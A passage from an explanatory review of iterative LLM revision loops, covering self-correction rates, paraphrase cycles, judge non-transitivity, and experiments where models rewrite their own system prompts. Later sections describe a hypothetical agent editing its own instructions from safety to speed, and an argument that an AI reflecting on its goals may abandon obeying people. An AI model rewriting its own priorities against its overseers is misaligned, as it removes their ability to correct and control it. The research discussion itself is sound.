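To see why a checklist helps so much, it is useful to split the two rates further. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) does this for a procedure that rewrites only the claims it has flagged as wrong:

CS = (share of errors flagged) × (share of flagged errors repaired)

1 − CL = (share of right claims flagged) × (share of those that the rewrite breaks).

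The worked example would result if the system flagged 40 per cent of its errors and 20 per cent of its right answers, and half the rewrites in each group changed the verdict.

A checklist raises the share of errors flagged, and Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often repair a response but fail to identify what needs repair. This is probably partly right. However, most of the checklists came from reference answers, and their items could name a fact or intermediate result that the response should contain, which helps with repairing the error as well as finding it.

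Models can also correct themselves without outside help when answers are easy to check. Stav and colleagues gave models logical formulas and asked for true/false values that satisfy them, which are hard to find but easy to verify. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all its right answers and repaired 74 per cent of the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, it kept 23 per cent of its right answers and repaired 12 per cent of the wrong ones.

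### Revising or answering afresh

A model that ignored its old answers and tried again would also change some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), five models answered 709 four-option questions about mathematical reasoning, then either revised their earlier answers or answered again without seeing them. The researchers repeated each condition ten times. GPT-4o scored 79.2 per cent when it revised and 79.4 per cent when it answered again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly but reliably worse when it revised, and the other models showed no reliable difference.

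Human annotators improved from 83 to 88 per cent on the same task, so the questions alone don't explain the revisers' poor results. Newer models did no better, with GPT-5.2 falling from 84.2 to 83.1 per cent. On a separate test about the order of events, Tao and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 scored 54.8 per cent after revising and 53.0 per cent on a fresh attempt. The difference was statistically significant, making it an exception to their claim that revision never reliably beat a fresh attempt.

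They also ran up to five passes with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and measured the information gained in each:

gain = log₂ P(right answer after the pass) − log₂ P(right answer before it).

Any gain came almost entirely from the first revision, and it was close to zero from then on. When a model revised its own answers, there was little gain even at the start. A gain of zero means that the chance of being right has stopped rising, so repairs balance losses:

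CS × (1 − a) = (1 − CL) × a.

This equation can hold while answers keep changing. It holds for any mix of questions if the model answers each one afresh in every round, so that its answers vary only through sampling noise. At the limit of the worked example, accuracy no longer rises, but 13 per cent of answers still switch between right and wrong in every round.

The same equation casts doubt on one sign that the models could detect their errors. Tao and colleagues cite as evidence that the models revised wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. But answering afresh would also change wrong answers more often, because they are concentrated on questions where the model is unsure. At 75 per cent first-pass accuracy, the lowest among the models, it would change wrong answers at least 3 times as often as right ones, and at 95 per cent, the highest, at least 18 times as often.

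A model that is told whether its answer was right doesn't need to detect its own errors. With this information, the five models kept between 97 and 99.9 per cent of their right answers, so CL was close to 1. CS ranged from 0.17 for Llama 3.1 405B to 0.41 for DeepSeek-R1. Picking at random among the three remaining options would have given 0.33. GPT-4o did no better than that and two models did worse, so these three still had trouble correcting answers they had been told were wrong.

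## Fixed points, cycles and drift in text a model keeps rewriting

A model revising a multiple-choice answer has only a few options, so it often returns to an earlier one by chance. This is very unlikely when it rewrites a paragraph, because there are so many possible wordings. Rewritten text is therefore a good place to look for genuine cycles, provided one can measure how much the text has changed.

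### Measuring change

The usual measure is the normalised edit distance d, which is the Levenshtein edit distance between two texts divided by the length of the longer one. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, so d runs from 0 for identical texts to 1. Turning "In this way" into "In this manner" takes five edits, and the longer phrase has 14 characters, so d = 5/14, or 0.36. This value is large even though the two phrases mean the same thing.

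At an exact fixed point, d between successive versions is 0. Wu and colleagues count a fixed point as approximate when d is below 0.02, or 2 per cent. In an abstract of 1,300 characters, that allows up to 25 character edits, and changing "increases" to "decreases" takes only two. Slow drift can also pass the test. A text that changed by 1.5 per cent every round would count as converged from the start, though fifty rounds could replace three-quarters of it.

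To detect alternation, Wang and colleagues compare each version T(i) with the one two rounds earlier. Over M rounds, their 2-periodicity score is

τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) × Σ d(T(i), T(i−2)),

where the sum runs from i = 3 to M. Perfect alternation between two texts scores 1, but so does a text that never changes. The score is therefore informative only alongside the distance between successive versions.

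| Behaviour | Distance to the previous version | Distance to the version two rounds back |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 0 | 0 |
| Cycle of two versions | Above 0 | 0 |
| Cycle of three versions | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Drift | Above 0 | Above 0 |

Telling a three-version cycle from drift requires looking back three rounds.

### Polishing an abstract until it stops changing

Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 polish 50 abstracts over ten rounds, giving it only the title and the latest version each time. All 50 reached an approximate fixed point within the ten rounds at both temperature settings.

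| | Temperature 0 | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one round that changed nothing | 100% | 94% |
| Average steps to the first such round | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Average steps to an approximate fixed point | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Average change in the last round | 0.03% | 0.55% |

The size of the edits decayed exponentially. At the default temperature, the average change was close to

d(t) = 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.007,

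with t = 0 for the first revision. This gives successive changes of about 6.6, 3.0, 1.6 and 1.1 per cent. The part above the floor of 0.7 per cent shrinks to about 40 per cent of its previous size each round.

Sampling noise is probably the source of the floor, because the changes almost vanish at temperature 0. One unchanged round at the default temperature therefore doesn't show that the text has reached a fixed point. Although 94 per cent of these runs had an unchanged round, 44 per cent changed in the last round, so at least 38 per cent must have stopped changing and then started again.

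Wu and colleagues also had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, first and tenth versions of ten abstracts from the temperature-0 runs. It chose the tenth every time. These runs typically stopped changing after two or three steps, so the tenth version was usually the same as the third, and the result is evidence for a few rounds of polishing rather than ten. It also relies on one model's choices about another model's style.

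### Paraphrases that alternate

Wang and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. The paraphrases from even-numbered rounds came to resemble one another, as did those from odd-numbered rounds, but the two groups remained different from each other. For English sentences, the 2-periodicity score, which measures this alternation, was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

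The alternation was hard to break. It continued when Wang and colleagues picked one of four differently worded prompts at random each round, when they rotated among four models, and when they raised the temperature to 1.5. Asking GPT-4o-mini for varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered its score on paragraphs only from 0.80 to 0.67. Even then, versions two rounds apart differed by only 0.33 on average, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase. Replacing 5 per cent of the text with synonyms after each round made little difference. Swapping words around did more, lowering the score from 0.77 to 0.62.

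Part of this regularity comes from the set-up, in which the model produced ten candidates each round and the procedure passed the most probable one to the next. When Wang and colleagues chose a candidate at random instead, the periodicity fell, so an ordinary chatbot conversation would probably be less regular.

Wang and colleagues say the cycles arise because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a paraphrase of A, then A is also a paraphrase of B. They measured how well a model could predict each version of a text from the version before or after it. At first, it could predict the new version from the old one much better than the old from the new. Over successive rounds, the old and new versions became about equally predictable from each other, as one would expect if the model were alternating between the same two texts.

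Their translation results need a different interpretation. Translating a text into Chinese and back scored 0.87, but the language had to alternate because the instructions did. The more informative result is that each return to English produced nearly the same English text, which is a fixed point of the two-step loop.

### Why one loop settles and the other alternates

A language model whose ratings never change can reach either a fixed point or a cycle. Suppose it rates three ways to open a sentence, with "In this way" highest, then "In this manner", then "Thus", and always picks the highest-rated opening available. If it may keep the current opening, it moves to "In this way" and stays there. If it has to change the opening every time, it ends up alternating between "In this way" and "In this manner".

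The model also predicts that if each new version has to differ from the last two, the opening should go through all three options in turn. Wang and colleagues ran almost this experiment by showing the language model the previous version as well as the current one and requiring a text that differed from both. The paraphrases began to repeat every three rounds instead of every two.

Gurkan and colleagues had a model repeatedly modify a program, asking at each step for "a small mutation" or for "minor but meaningful modifications". Their cycle counts imply that no step in these 60 chains of 300 steps left the program unchanged. But every chain went back and forth between two programs at least once, and one published chain spent most of its 300 steps doing so. When the request was for "exploratory modifications", however, 29 of 30 chains included at least one step where the model changed nothing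 despite being asked to.

So a request to reword or alter a text tends to remove the fixed points, and asking the model to improve the text doesn't always restore them. Wang and colleagues also found alternation when the prompt was "Please polish the following text", which scored 0.86, compared with 0.80 for paraphrasing. A text that had stopped changing could also have produced that score, but the distances between successive versions showed the alternating pattern too.

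Wu and colleagues used a much more restrictive prompt. They instructed the model to revise only for a genuine improvement, to leave a sentence alone if it is already optimal, and to avoid needless paraphrasing and synonym swaps. These rules forbid the kinds of change that made up most of the paraphrase cycles. A model that is simply asked to polish a text may infer that the text needs polishing, much as an instruction to find a fault implies that there is one.

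Explicit permission to leave a text alone therefore explains the results better than the difference between "improve" and "reword", but it doesn't explain everything. When Peitek and colleagues simply asked GPT-5.1 to make code more readable, the code mostly settled, even when they had first replaced its names with meaningless ones or deleted its comments. GPT-5.1 is also much newer than the models in the paraphrase study, and code may have fewer equally good versions than prose. A direct test would be to delete the rules about restraint from the abstract-polishing prompt and run GPT-5.5 again.

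In these cycles, the model replaces the current wording only when the instruction, or the model's reading of it, requires a different one, so none of them is decision instability in the strict sense.

### Settling in meaning but not in wording

A text can also keep its meaning while its wording changes indefinitely. Tacheny asked a small open model to rewrite the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations" fifty times in a row, each time making it slightly more natural and fluent while "preserving the meaning exactly".

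Tacheny measured meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. On a scale where 1 means identical, each version scored between 0.82 and 0.95 against the one before it, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. The loop had settled by this measure, but it was still drifting by edit distance, because no sentence in the published list repeats an earlier one.

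The meaning also changed slightly. By the last round, music was "fostering connections across cultures and time zones". The mention of generations had disappeared, although each rewrite had changed little.

Tacheny's method counted the groups of versions where the loop settled, and the count depended on how far each group was allowed to spread. It found five successive groups with a narrow limit, then two and finally one as the limit was widened.

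Tacheny's summarise-and-negate loop changed the text much more at each step. Similarity between successive versions was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2. The text didn't alternate between two versions, even though negating an idea twice should restore it. A summary discards detail, and an abstract idea can be negated in many ways, so the next step can't recover the earlier text. This fits the explanation that paraphrases cycle because paraphrasing is reversible.

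Tacheny concludes that the prompt, rather than the model, controls which behaviour appears. The experiment can't establish the second half of that claim, because it used one model and one starting sentence. Gurkan and colleagues compared seven models on the same four prompts and found large differences. Over 300 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 distinct programs, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301, counting the starting program. Models that explored widely under one prompt tended to do so under the others, though each combination had only one run. The model therefore matters as well as the prompt. (If a loop also rewrites its own system prompt, it can change its own behaviour along the way.)

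### Twelve rounds of "improve it"

Most users give less careful instructions than these researchers. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) tested vague requests such as "improve it" and "make it better" alongside more specific ones. Four models worked for twelve turns on 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, code and mathematics. The paper summarises the usual course as convergence on a plausible solution, then gradual drift, then collapse, although "collapse" covers quite different outcomes.

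For tasks that involved revising ideas, Javaji and colleagues measured the share of two- and three-word phrases in each response that hadn't appeared in earlier turns. When asked for more novelty, Claude Sonnet 4 still produced 84 per cent new phrases on the last turn. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was below 9 per cent under every prompt, even though its final response to the novelty request was over 16 times as long as its first. Llama's content was close to a fixed point even as its text grew.

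Code got worse quickly. When models were asked to maximise speed, Claude's first solutions passed the tests 90 per cent of the time, but the stronger models' pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. When the requests were vague, Claude's code eventually grew to more than 40 times its original length.

The set-up probably explains much of this decline. After the first turn, each model saw only its own last output and the request to improve it. It no longer had the original problem, so it had no way to check whether a rewrite still did what the tests required. A coding agent that keeps the task description or runs the tests each round has information these models lacked.

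In mathematics, by contrast, accuracy rose from 32 to 45 per cent for Claude and from 7 to 41 per cent for Llama, and most of the new correct solutions appeared after turn seven. Asking for more detail on each step worked best, raising Llama's accuracy to 82 per cent, while asking for an alternative method left it at or below 22 per cent.

The Llama result is doubtful. When Llama was asked to elaborate, only about 1 per cent of its phrases were new by the last turn, so its text had nearly stopped changing while its measured accuracy was rising steeply. A Gemini model graded all twelve turns together, with access to the correct solution, and may have graded more leniently as the explanations grew longer. Checking the final answers with a program would show whether accuracy really improved.

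### How easily a settled loop moves

A loop that has settled may still be easy to dislodge. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) ran 30-step loops with GPT-4o-mini, inserted text partway through, and checked where each run ended. Kaplanski grouped the texts by their embeddings and compared each disturbed run with an undisturbed run from the same prompt.

Two undisturbed runs with identical prompts ended in different groups about 35 per cent of the time because of random sampling alone. When each step added to a growing transcript, about 40 tokens of plausible-looking text were enough to make half of the disturbed runs end in a different group from their partners. That proportion levelled off near 67 per cent, so the disturbance added at most about 32 percentage points to the effect of random sampling.

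A disturbed run may end in a different group from its undisturbed partner even if the disturbance had no lasting effect. Kaplanski therefore also counted runs that left their original group at the disturbance and were outside it at the end. When the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, about 36 per cent of runs did this at the largest dose tested, 400 tokens. Only about 16 per cent stayed in the group the disturbance had moved them to. The loop usually discarded the inserted text before the run ended.

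When the model kept the full history, inserting 400 tokens of text moved about half of the runs out of their original group permanently, and inserting 1,500 tokens moved 75 to 80 per cent. Longer memory made the loop easier to redirect permanently because the inserted text stayed in the context. Large insertions of varied text moved 74 to 79 per cent of runs out of their group permanently, compared with 54 to 58 per cent for large insertions that repeated a single passage.

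Nearly all the loops that pass on only the latest draft switched groups when inserted text replaced that draft, because the inserted text became the next state. When Kaplanski instead let the model see the text for one step without overwriting its draft, only 12 to 32 per cent switched, so these loops were less fragile than they first appeared.

### A judge that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C

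Some loops use a separate judge, often another language model, to compare the old and new drafts, and keep the one it prefers. Such a loop can cycle even if the judge is allowed to choose the current draft and every step is deterministic.

Suppose the operator of the database agent needs a notice telling customers about the move. The judge ranks three drafts on three criteria. Between any two drafts, it prefers the one that ranks higher on more criteria.

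| Criterion | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Brevity | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Tone | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |

Draft B beats draft A on detail and brevity. Draft C beats B on detail and tone. But A beats C on brevity and tone, so the loop returns to A. Each comparison is reasonable, but the preferences are non-transitive, meaning they don't fit any single ranking from best to worst.

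This differs from a self-undermining evaluation, because the judge prefers B to A whichever of them is the current draft. It also requires at least three drafts, because a consistent judge choosing between only two would pick the same winner every time.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare responses from three models at a time. In 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of cases its preferences were non-transitive, meaning that it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The rate was highest when all three models were about equally good. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was 21 to 23 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from choosing at random between each pair.

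The order in which the judge sees the responses is part of the cause. In over 96 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's cases, at least one of the three comparisons depended on order. But GPT-4-Turbo's preferences sometimes formed a cycle even when none of the three depended on order. Having the judge reason step by step reduced the order effect but produced more non-transitive preferences.

Newer judges can also have cyclic preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of preferences between long answers, reports cycles in 4.7 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. These rates aren't directly comparable with the others, because the study excluded some sets of three answers as untestable.

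Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, 0.8 to 4.1 per cent of sets of three summaries formed a cycle. Because eight summaries contain 56 sets of three, even a low rate can leave many documents with at least one cycle. Across the judges and the four criteria tested, between 33 and 67 per cent of documents had one or more. GPT-4o-mini's average rate was 1.4 per cent of sets. If each set had an independent chance of forming a cycle at that rate, about 55 per cent of documents would have at least one, compared with the actual 47 per cent. Mistral Small's cycles were more concentrated in particular documents, and 30 per cent of the sets for its worst document formed one.

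A cycle among three drafts doesn't prove that the judge has circular preferences, because random mistakes can produce the same result. Suppose a judge has a fixed ranking but gets each comparison wrong with probability e, independently. The three results then form a cycle with probability

(1 − e)² × e + e² × (1 − e) = e(1 − e).

Error rates of about 4 to 9 per cent would be enough to produce GPT-4-Turbo's figures. Xu and colleagues suggest that its preferences between similar responses resemble rock-paper-scissors. But a judge would also make more mistakes when responses are similar, so the higher rate of cycles for evenly matched models fits both explanations. Running the same comparisons repeatedly would help separate them, since a cycle caused by random mistakes should appear in only some runs, while one caused by the judge's criteria should recur in the same direction.

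If one draft beats all the others, a revision loop keeps it once it appears, even if preferences among the weaker drafts form a lasting cycle. The loop can continue forever only if every draft loses to some other draft that the writer keeps proposing. None of these studies reports how often that happens. However, successive revisions of one text are usually close in quality, and GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were least consistent when texts were close in quality.

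## Models that rewrite their own instructions

A judge with circular preferences can keep a revision loop going forever, even though its standard stays the same. A model that revises its own system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation, can also change the standard, because the new prompt may alter what the model counts as an improvement in the next round.

Suppose the database agent is allowed to edit its own instructions, which begin as "put safety first". It notes that customers are at risk for as long as they stay on the old server, so for the sake of safety it changes the instructions to "put speed first". It then judges that the worst outcome for speed is a failed move that would take weeks to repair, so it changes the instructions back.

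Let V(y | x) be the rating the agent gives to instructions y while it follows instructions x. Instructions x are a fixed point only if

V(x | x) ≥ V(y | x) for every alternative y it considers.

This has the same form as Jeffrey's test, except that adopting an option changes the agent's values instead of its beliefs. Decision instability can therefore arise without a predictor, as in the cases Kusser and Spohn described. But if each set of instructions makes the agent prefer that set, the agent keeps whichever it starts with.

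The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls a system self-referential when it can change parts of its own update rule. If an agent also carries memories from one round to the next, restoring an old prompt may not restore the old behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 mini. The agent scored 2.0 for decisiveness under a prompt describing a careful agent and 7.0 under one describing a decisive agent. After the agent had stored memories under the decisive prompt, restoring the careful prompt lowered the score only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the shift (3.4 of 5 points) remained.

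The test used only five tasks. The memories also recorded that users liked fast, confident replies, so the agent may have been following its users' wishes. A run that stored the same memories but kept the careful prompt throughout would have shown how much of the effect came from the edited prompt.

### Six models, three framings

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models edit their own system prompts. Each run started from an empty prompt. In each round, the model read the current prompt, drafted a replacement, and tested the draft by talking to a copy of itself that used it. The model could then adopt the draft, abandon it, or end the run by declaring itself finished. Otherwise, runs normally stopped after 20 adopted prompts.

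The task had three framings: no set goal, an instruction for the model to make itself happier, and an instruction to create a better version of itself. All three included a statement that stopping was acceptable. Each model ran three times with each framing, for a total of 54 runs.

| Model | Finished: no goal | Finished: happier | Finished: better | Finished: all runs | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
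| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% | 4% |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the framing. That conclusion is based largely on the two Claude models, which stopped every time. The other four stopped in 9 of 12 runs with no goal, 3 of 12 when asked to become happier, and 1 of 12 when asked to become better. Framing made a large difference for these four, in the direction one would expect if asking for a better version implies that the present one isn't good enough.

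With only three runs per combination, one different result changes a rate by 33 percentage points. Each company may also add hidden instructions and safety layers, so some of the differences may not come from the models themselves. A technical limit ended all three of Grok's "better" runs after 18 or 19 prompts, so nobody knows whether they would have stopped later.

The link between rejecting drafts and stopping comes partly from how rejections are counted. If a model writes several drafts and then declares itself finished, all of those drafts count as rejected. This affects Opus most, because it adopted only 25 prompts in nine runs. Gemini rejected 44 per cent of its drafts and still rarely stopped.

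### How the others kept going

To see whether GPT-4o would eventually stop by itself past the cap, Stroganov let one run continue to 101 prompts, but the model never declared itself finished. The prompt stayed at roughly 200 to 300 words for most of the run. In GPT-4o's "better" runs, about 30 per cent of the distinct words were typically new in each version. GPT-4o described the 50th version as a "remarkable evolution", but it had kept the same eight sections as the 49th and replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded", "Adaptive" with "Dynamic" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering".

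Grok's edits were much smaller. In one round it added "health literacy" to a list and called this "a genuine step forward". Grok's prompt had practically settled when judged by a wording test like the one Wu and colleagues used for abstracts, but Grok kept revising it. GPT-4o's wording was still drifting.

Gemini came closest to a cycle. In one "happier" run it gave itself a series of personas, and each began by criticising the last. The Gardener replaced the Weaver because a tapestry "is dead; it does not grow", and the Resonator replaced the Gardener because tending things was a burden. The Weaver appeared in the 10th, 14th and 19th prompts, and the Gardener followed it every time.

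This could be decision instability, since adopting a persona seems to expose its faults, but Gemini may also have found faults because the request for a happier version implied that something was wrong with the current one. When asked for a better version, Gemini produced a progression of personas without returning to earlier ones, and when given no goal, it created no personas. Showing Gemini the Weaver and the Gardener side by side, with each marked as current in turn, would distinguish circular preferences among the personas from a tendency to reject whichever one is current.

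It is also unclear how far the standard could move in any of these runs. The revising model's system prompt described the experiment, and the model read its self-written prompt through a tool. The self-written prompt could influence the next revision, but apparently as text to read rather than as active instructions.

### Were the later prompts better?

Stroganov checked a sample of the edits from the "better" runs. For each edit, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The same model, running the old prompt, then judged which answer was better without being told which prompt had produced it. It judged each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. Gemini was no longer available for this test.

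| Model | First prompt against no prompt: better / worse / no clear preference | Later edits: better / worse / no clear preference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 / 0 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 4 / 3 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 3 / 6 / 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 19 |

GPT-5.1's later edits to its prompt worsened its answers twice as often as they improved them, usually because longer prompts produced wordier and less concrete replies. Even a model's first prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

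Stroganov takes the GPT-4o result to mean that the model's revisions didn't change its answers, but the result may have more to do with GPT-4o as a judge. A judge that guessed at random would pick the same answer in both orders about half the time. GPT-4o switched answers when their order was swapped in all 20 comparisons, which would happen by chance about once in a million tries, so it must have been choosing by position. Another judge might still have noticed differences between the answers. Using one outside judge for every model would settle this and make the rows of the table comparable.

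A second judge, the same model with no self-written prompt, agreed with the first in 51 of the 60 comparisons of later edits. This suggests the self-written prompts hardly changed the models' standards, although in some of these agreements neither judge may have had a clear preference. No judge used the new prompt. A direct test for decision instability would have the model judge the same pair of answers under each prompt, to see whether it favours the new prompt when using the old one and the old prompt when using the new one.

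The models' own testing was also weak. In 631 notes and explanations from these runs, the models never mentioned that an apparent difference between two prompts might be due to chance, although every test conversation involved random sampling.

### Is stopping early good judgement?

Opus gave sensible reasons for stopping. In one run it reported that tests of 19 scenarios had revealed no clear failures, and that it could find no change that would improve its behaviour. The two Claude models held 14 to 18 test conversations per adopted prompt, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 held fewer than 3. The Claude models did not always stop at the same point, and one Opus run adopted ten prompts before stopping.

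The models could have produced the same record, including the reasons they gave, if they had a habit of stopping. Every run began from an empty prompt, so the runs didn't test whether the models would keep editing a prompt that had something wrong with it. The audit provides little further evidence. The Claude models made only three later edits in the "better" runs, and the six comparisons split evenly between better, worse and no clear preference. This would be expected if little remained to improve, but six comparisons are too few to establish that.

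Planting a fault in the starting prompt, such as an instruction to invent references when none are available, would be more informative. A model with good judgement should repair the fault before it stops, and should take more rounds to revise a badly flawed prompt than a sound one. A model that stops out of habit would take a similar number of rounds either way. Experimenters could also restart the loop several times from a prompt that a model had declared finished, to check whether it stopped by chance. They could also make the model continue past its stopping point and have an outside judge score the extra revisions. If these often improved the prompt, the model had stopped too soon.

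The same tests apply to GPT-4o, whose persistence may be just as much of a habit.

### The values in the prompts

For every model, clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in at least five of the nine runs, and they were already present in the first prompts. Stroganov found no prompt that embraced deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power. The models may simply have been writing down values they had already learned in training. For all five models still available, the final prompts were more similar to the model's own answers to direct questions about its values than to the other models' answers.

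The vocabulary was less stable than this suggests. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped all its words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Sonnet cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The shortened prompt doesn't mention helping anyone, but a model trained to be helpful would probably still help. A prompt can also keep the word "honest" while the model's behaviour gets worse. A prompt's wording is therefore poor evidence of whether the model's behaviour has changed.

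### Getting worse against a fixed standard

A model can also damage its own instructions when the standard for judging them stays fixed. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) at Massachusetts General Hospital studied a system that rewrites its own prompt for finding symptoms in doctors' notes. Clinicians had already labelled the notes, so every prompt had an objective score.

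The system started with only the name of a symptom and classified 200 development notes. If it missed too many cases, one component explained the misses and another loosened the prompt. If it raised too many false alarms, a different pair tightened it. This went on for up to seven iterations, with Llama 3.1 70B at temperature 0 doing all the work. Cagan and colleagues then scored the prompts on 200 other notes, using

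F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of cases found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of cases missed. A perfect score is 1.

| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, first iteration | F1, seventh iteration | F1 with guiding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

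The share of brain fog cases that the classifier found swung between none and all. Only six of the 200 notes were cases, so each counted for 17 percentage points, and small changes of wording could have large effects. The problem didn't show up in overall accuracy, because a classifier that never reports brain fog is right 97 per cent of the time. Performance fell far more for shortness of breath, the most common of the three symptoms, than for chest pain, which doesn't fit Cagan and colleagues' claim that the damage was greater for rarer symptoms.

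A prompt's true score doesn't depend on whether the system is currently using it, so this isn't decision instability. The likelier cause is that each revision responded to only one kind of error. Tightening the prompt created misses, and loosening it created false alarms. The man in Damascus overshot in a similar way when his steps were too large.

The guiding agent in the last column told the system to try another direction whenever an iteration failed to improve. For brain fog, it produced the best score on the development notes (0.47) but found nothing useful in the new notes. A second remedy let all seven iterations finish and then picked the one with the best development score. Cagan and colleagues conclude that choosing afterwards works better than steering. But the second remedy picked the first iteration for all three symptoms, so stopping there would have given the same results.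 The guiding agent also did better than the unguided seventh iteration on the two more common symptoms, so the case against steering rests mostly on six patients with brain fog.

### Stepping back and changing priorities

The models discussed so far changed their written instructions. A more far-reaching worry is that an AI might reconsider the priorities that training gave it. James Lucassen set out the argument in four steps in a 2024 forum post, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*. By "unreflective alignment" he means good behaviour that might not survive the AI's examination of its own values.

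1. Long tasks require an agent to step back, which means dropping an approach that isn't working and returning to the larger goal to choose another. An agent that never does this gets stuck, and one that does it constantly makes no progress.
2. Agents need this skill in tasks of every kind and size, so what they learn about it should carry over widely.
3. The most efficient rule is to step back exactly when doing so would change one's priorities. An agent that applied this rule to "do what people tell me" would examine that goal in just those cases where it would then abandon it.
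4. Unless somebody has designed the AI's values to withstand such an examination, the values it ends up with may be bad ones.

The rule in the third step resembles a test for ratifiability, because it marks a priority as defective if the agent would replace it on review. An agent that fails the test once won't necessarily waver, because it could adopt new priorities that pass and keep them for good. The danger Lucassen describes is a lasting change in the wrong direction.

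Lucassen had his own doubts, because all four steps have to hold and people seem to be a counterexample. They step back from small tasks easily but seldom question their main goals in life. A commenter replied that most people's life plans rarely fail outright, whereas an AI doing difficult research would fail often and so have to question higher and higher goals. Lucassen agreed that this weakened the human example. He thought more frequent questioning would give developers more episodes to catch, but would not make catching them impossible.

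*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports three preliminary tests on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two tested stepping back, one with quadratic equations and the other with repeated choices among uncertain rewards. The third looked for circular preferences about the card game Dominion. GPT-4 had fewer of these than GPT-3.5, but chose to remove them every time. The paper uses "preference instability" to mean a readiness to change one's preferences on reflection. But in a revision loop, removing a circular preference would make the choices more stable.

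In a later paper, *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models that prefer A to B also prefer an improved version of A to B, as coherent preferences would require. Even the most capable models often failed this test, and coherence didn't appear to rise with capability.

Little work has followed up directly on whether reflection changes goals. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) calls the 2024 tests the most relevant experiments to date but notes that they didn't study reasoning about top-level goals. In the discussion below it, one reader objected that reasoning about a goal needn't change it, just as people can question their thirst and still be thirsty. The reply was that hunger strikers act against their drives for a goal they reached by reasoning.

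*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a world short of water, inhabited by 25 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 with different personas. These agents could revise their stated values, but not their training. Each had a fixed original profile and a current one that it could edit when it had gathered enough important memories to trigger reflection. Over 40 time steps, five agents revised their profiles at the lowest threshold for reflection, two at the middle one and one at the highest. Each setting was run only once, so these numbers are only suggestive, but they fit the expectation that more chances to reflect produce more revisions.

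In a separate set of longer runs, the agents added 111 moral rules to their profiles, 27 of which were about not deceiving themselves. Nobody had suggested self-deception to them, but the instructions asked each agent to compare its two profiles and decide whether it had changed, which may have encouraged such confessions. One agent, Hale, rewrote its profile five times in a single run without completing a trade, and eventually described itself as "capable of self-deception".

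## Debates and committees of models over many rounds

When several models discuss a question, each revises its answer in response to the others' answers as well as its own. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard procedure.

1. Several agents, usually copies of one model, answer the question independently.
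2. Each agent receives the others' answers and reasoning, along with its own previous answer.
3. Each agent answers again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds.
4. The system returns the majority answer, or the shared one if the agents agree.

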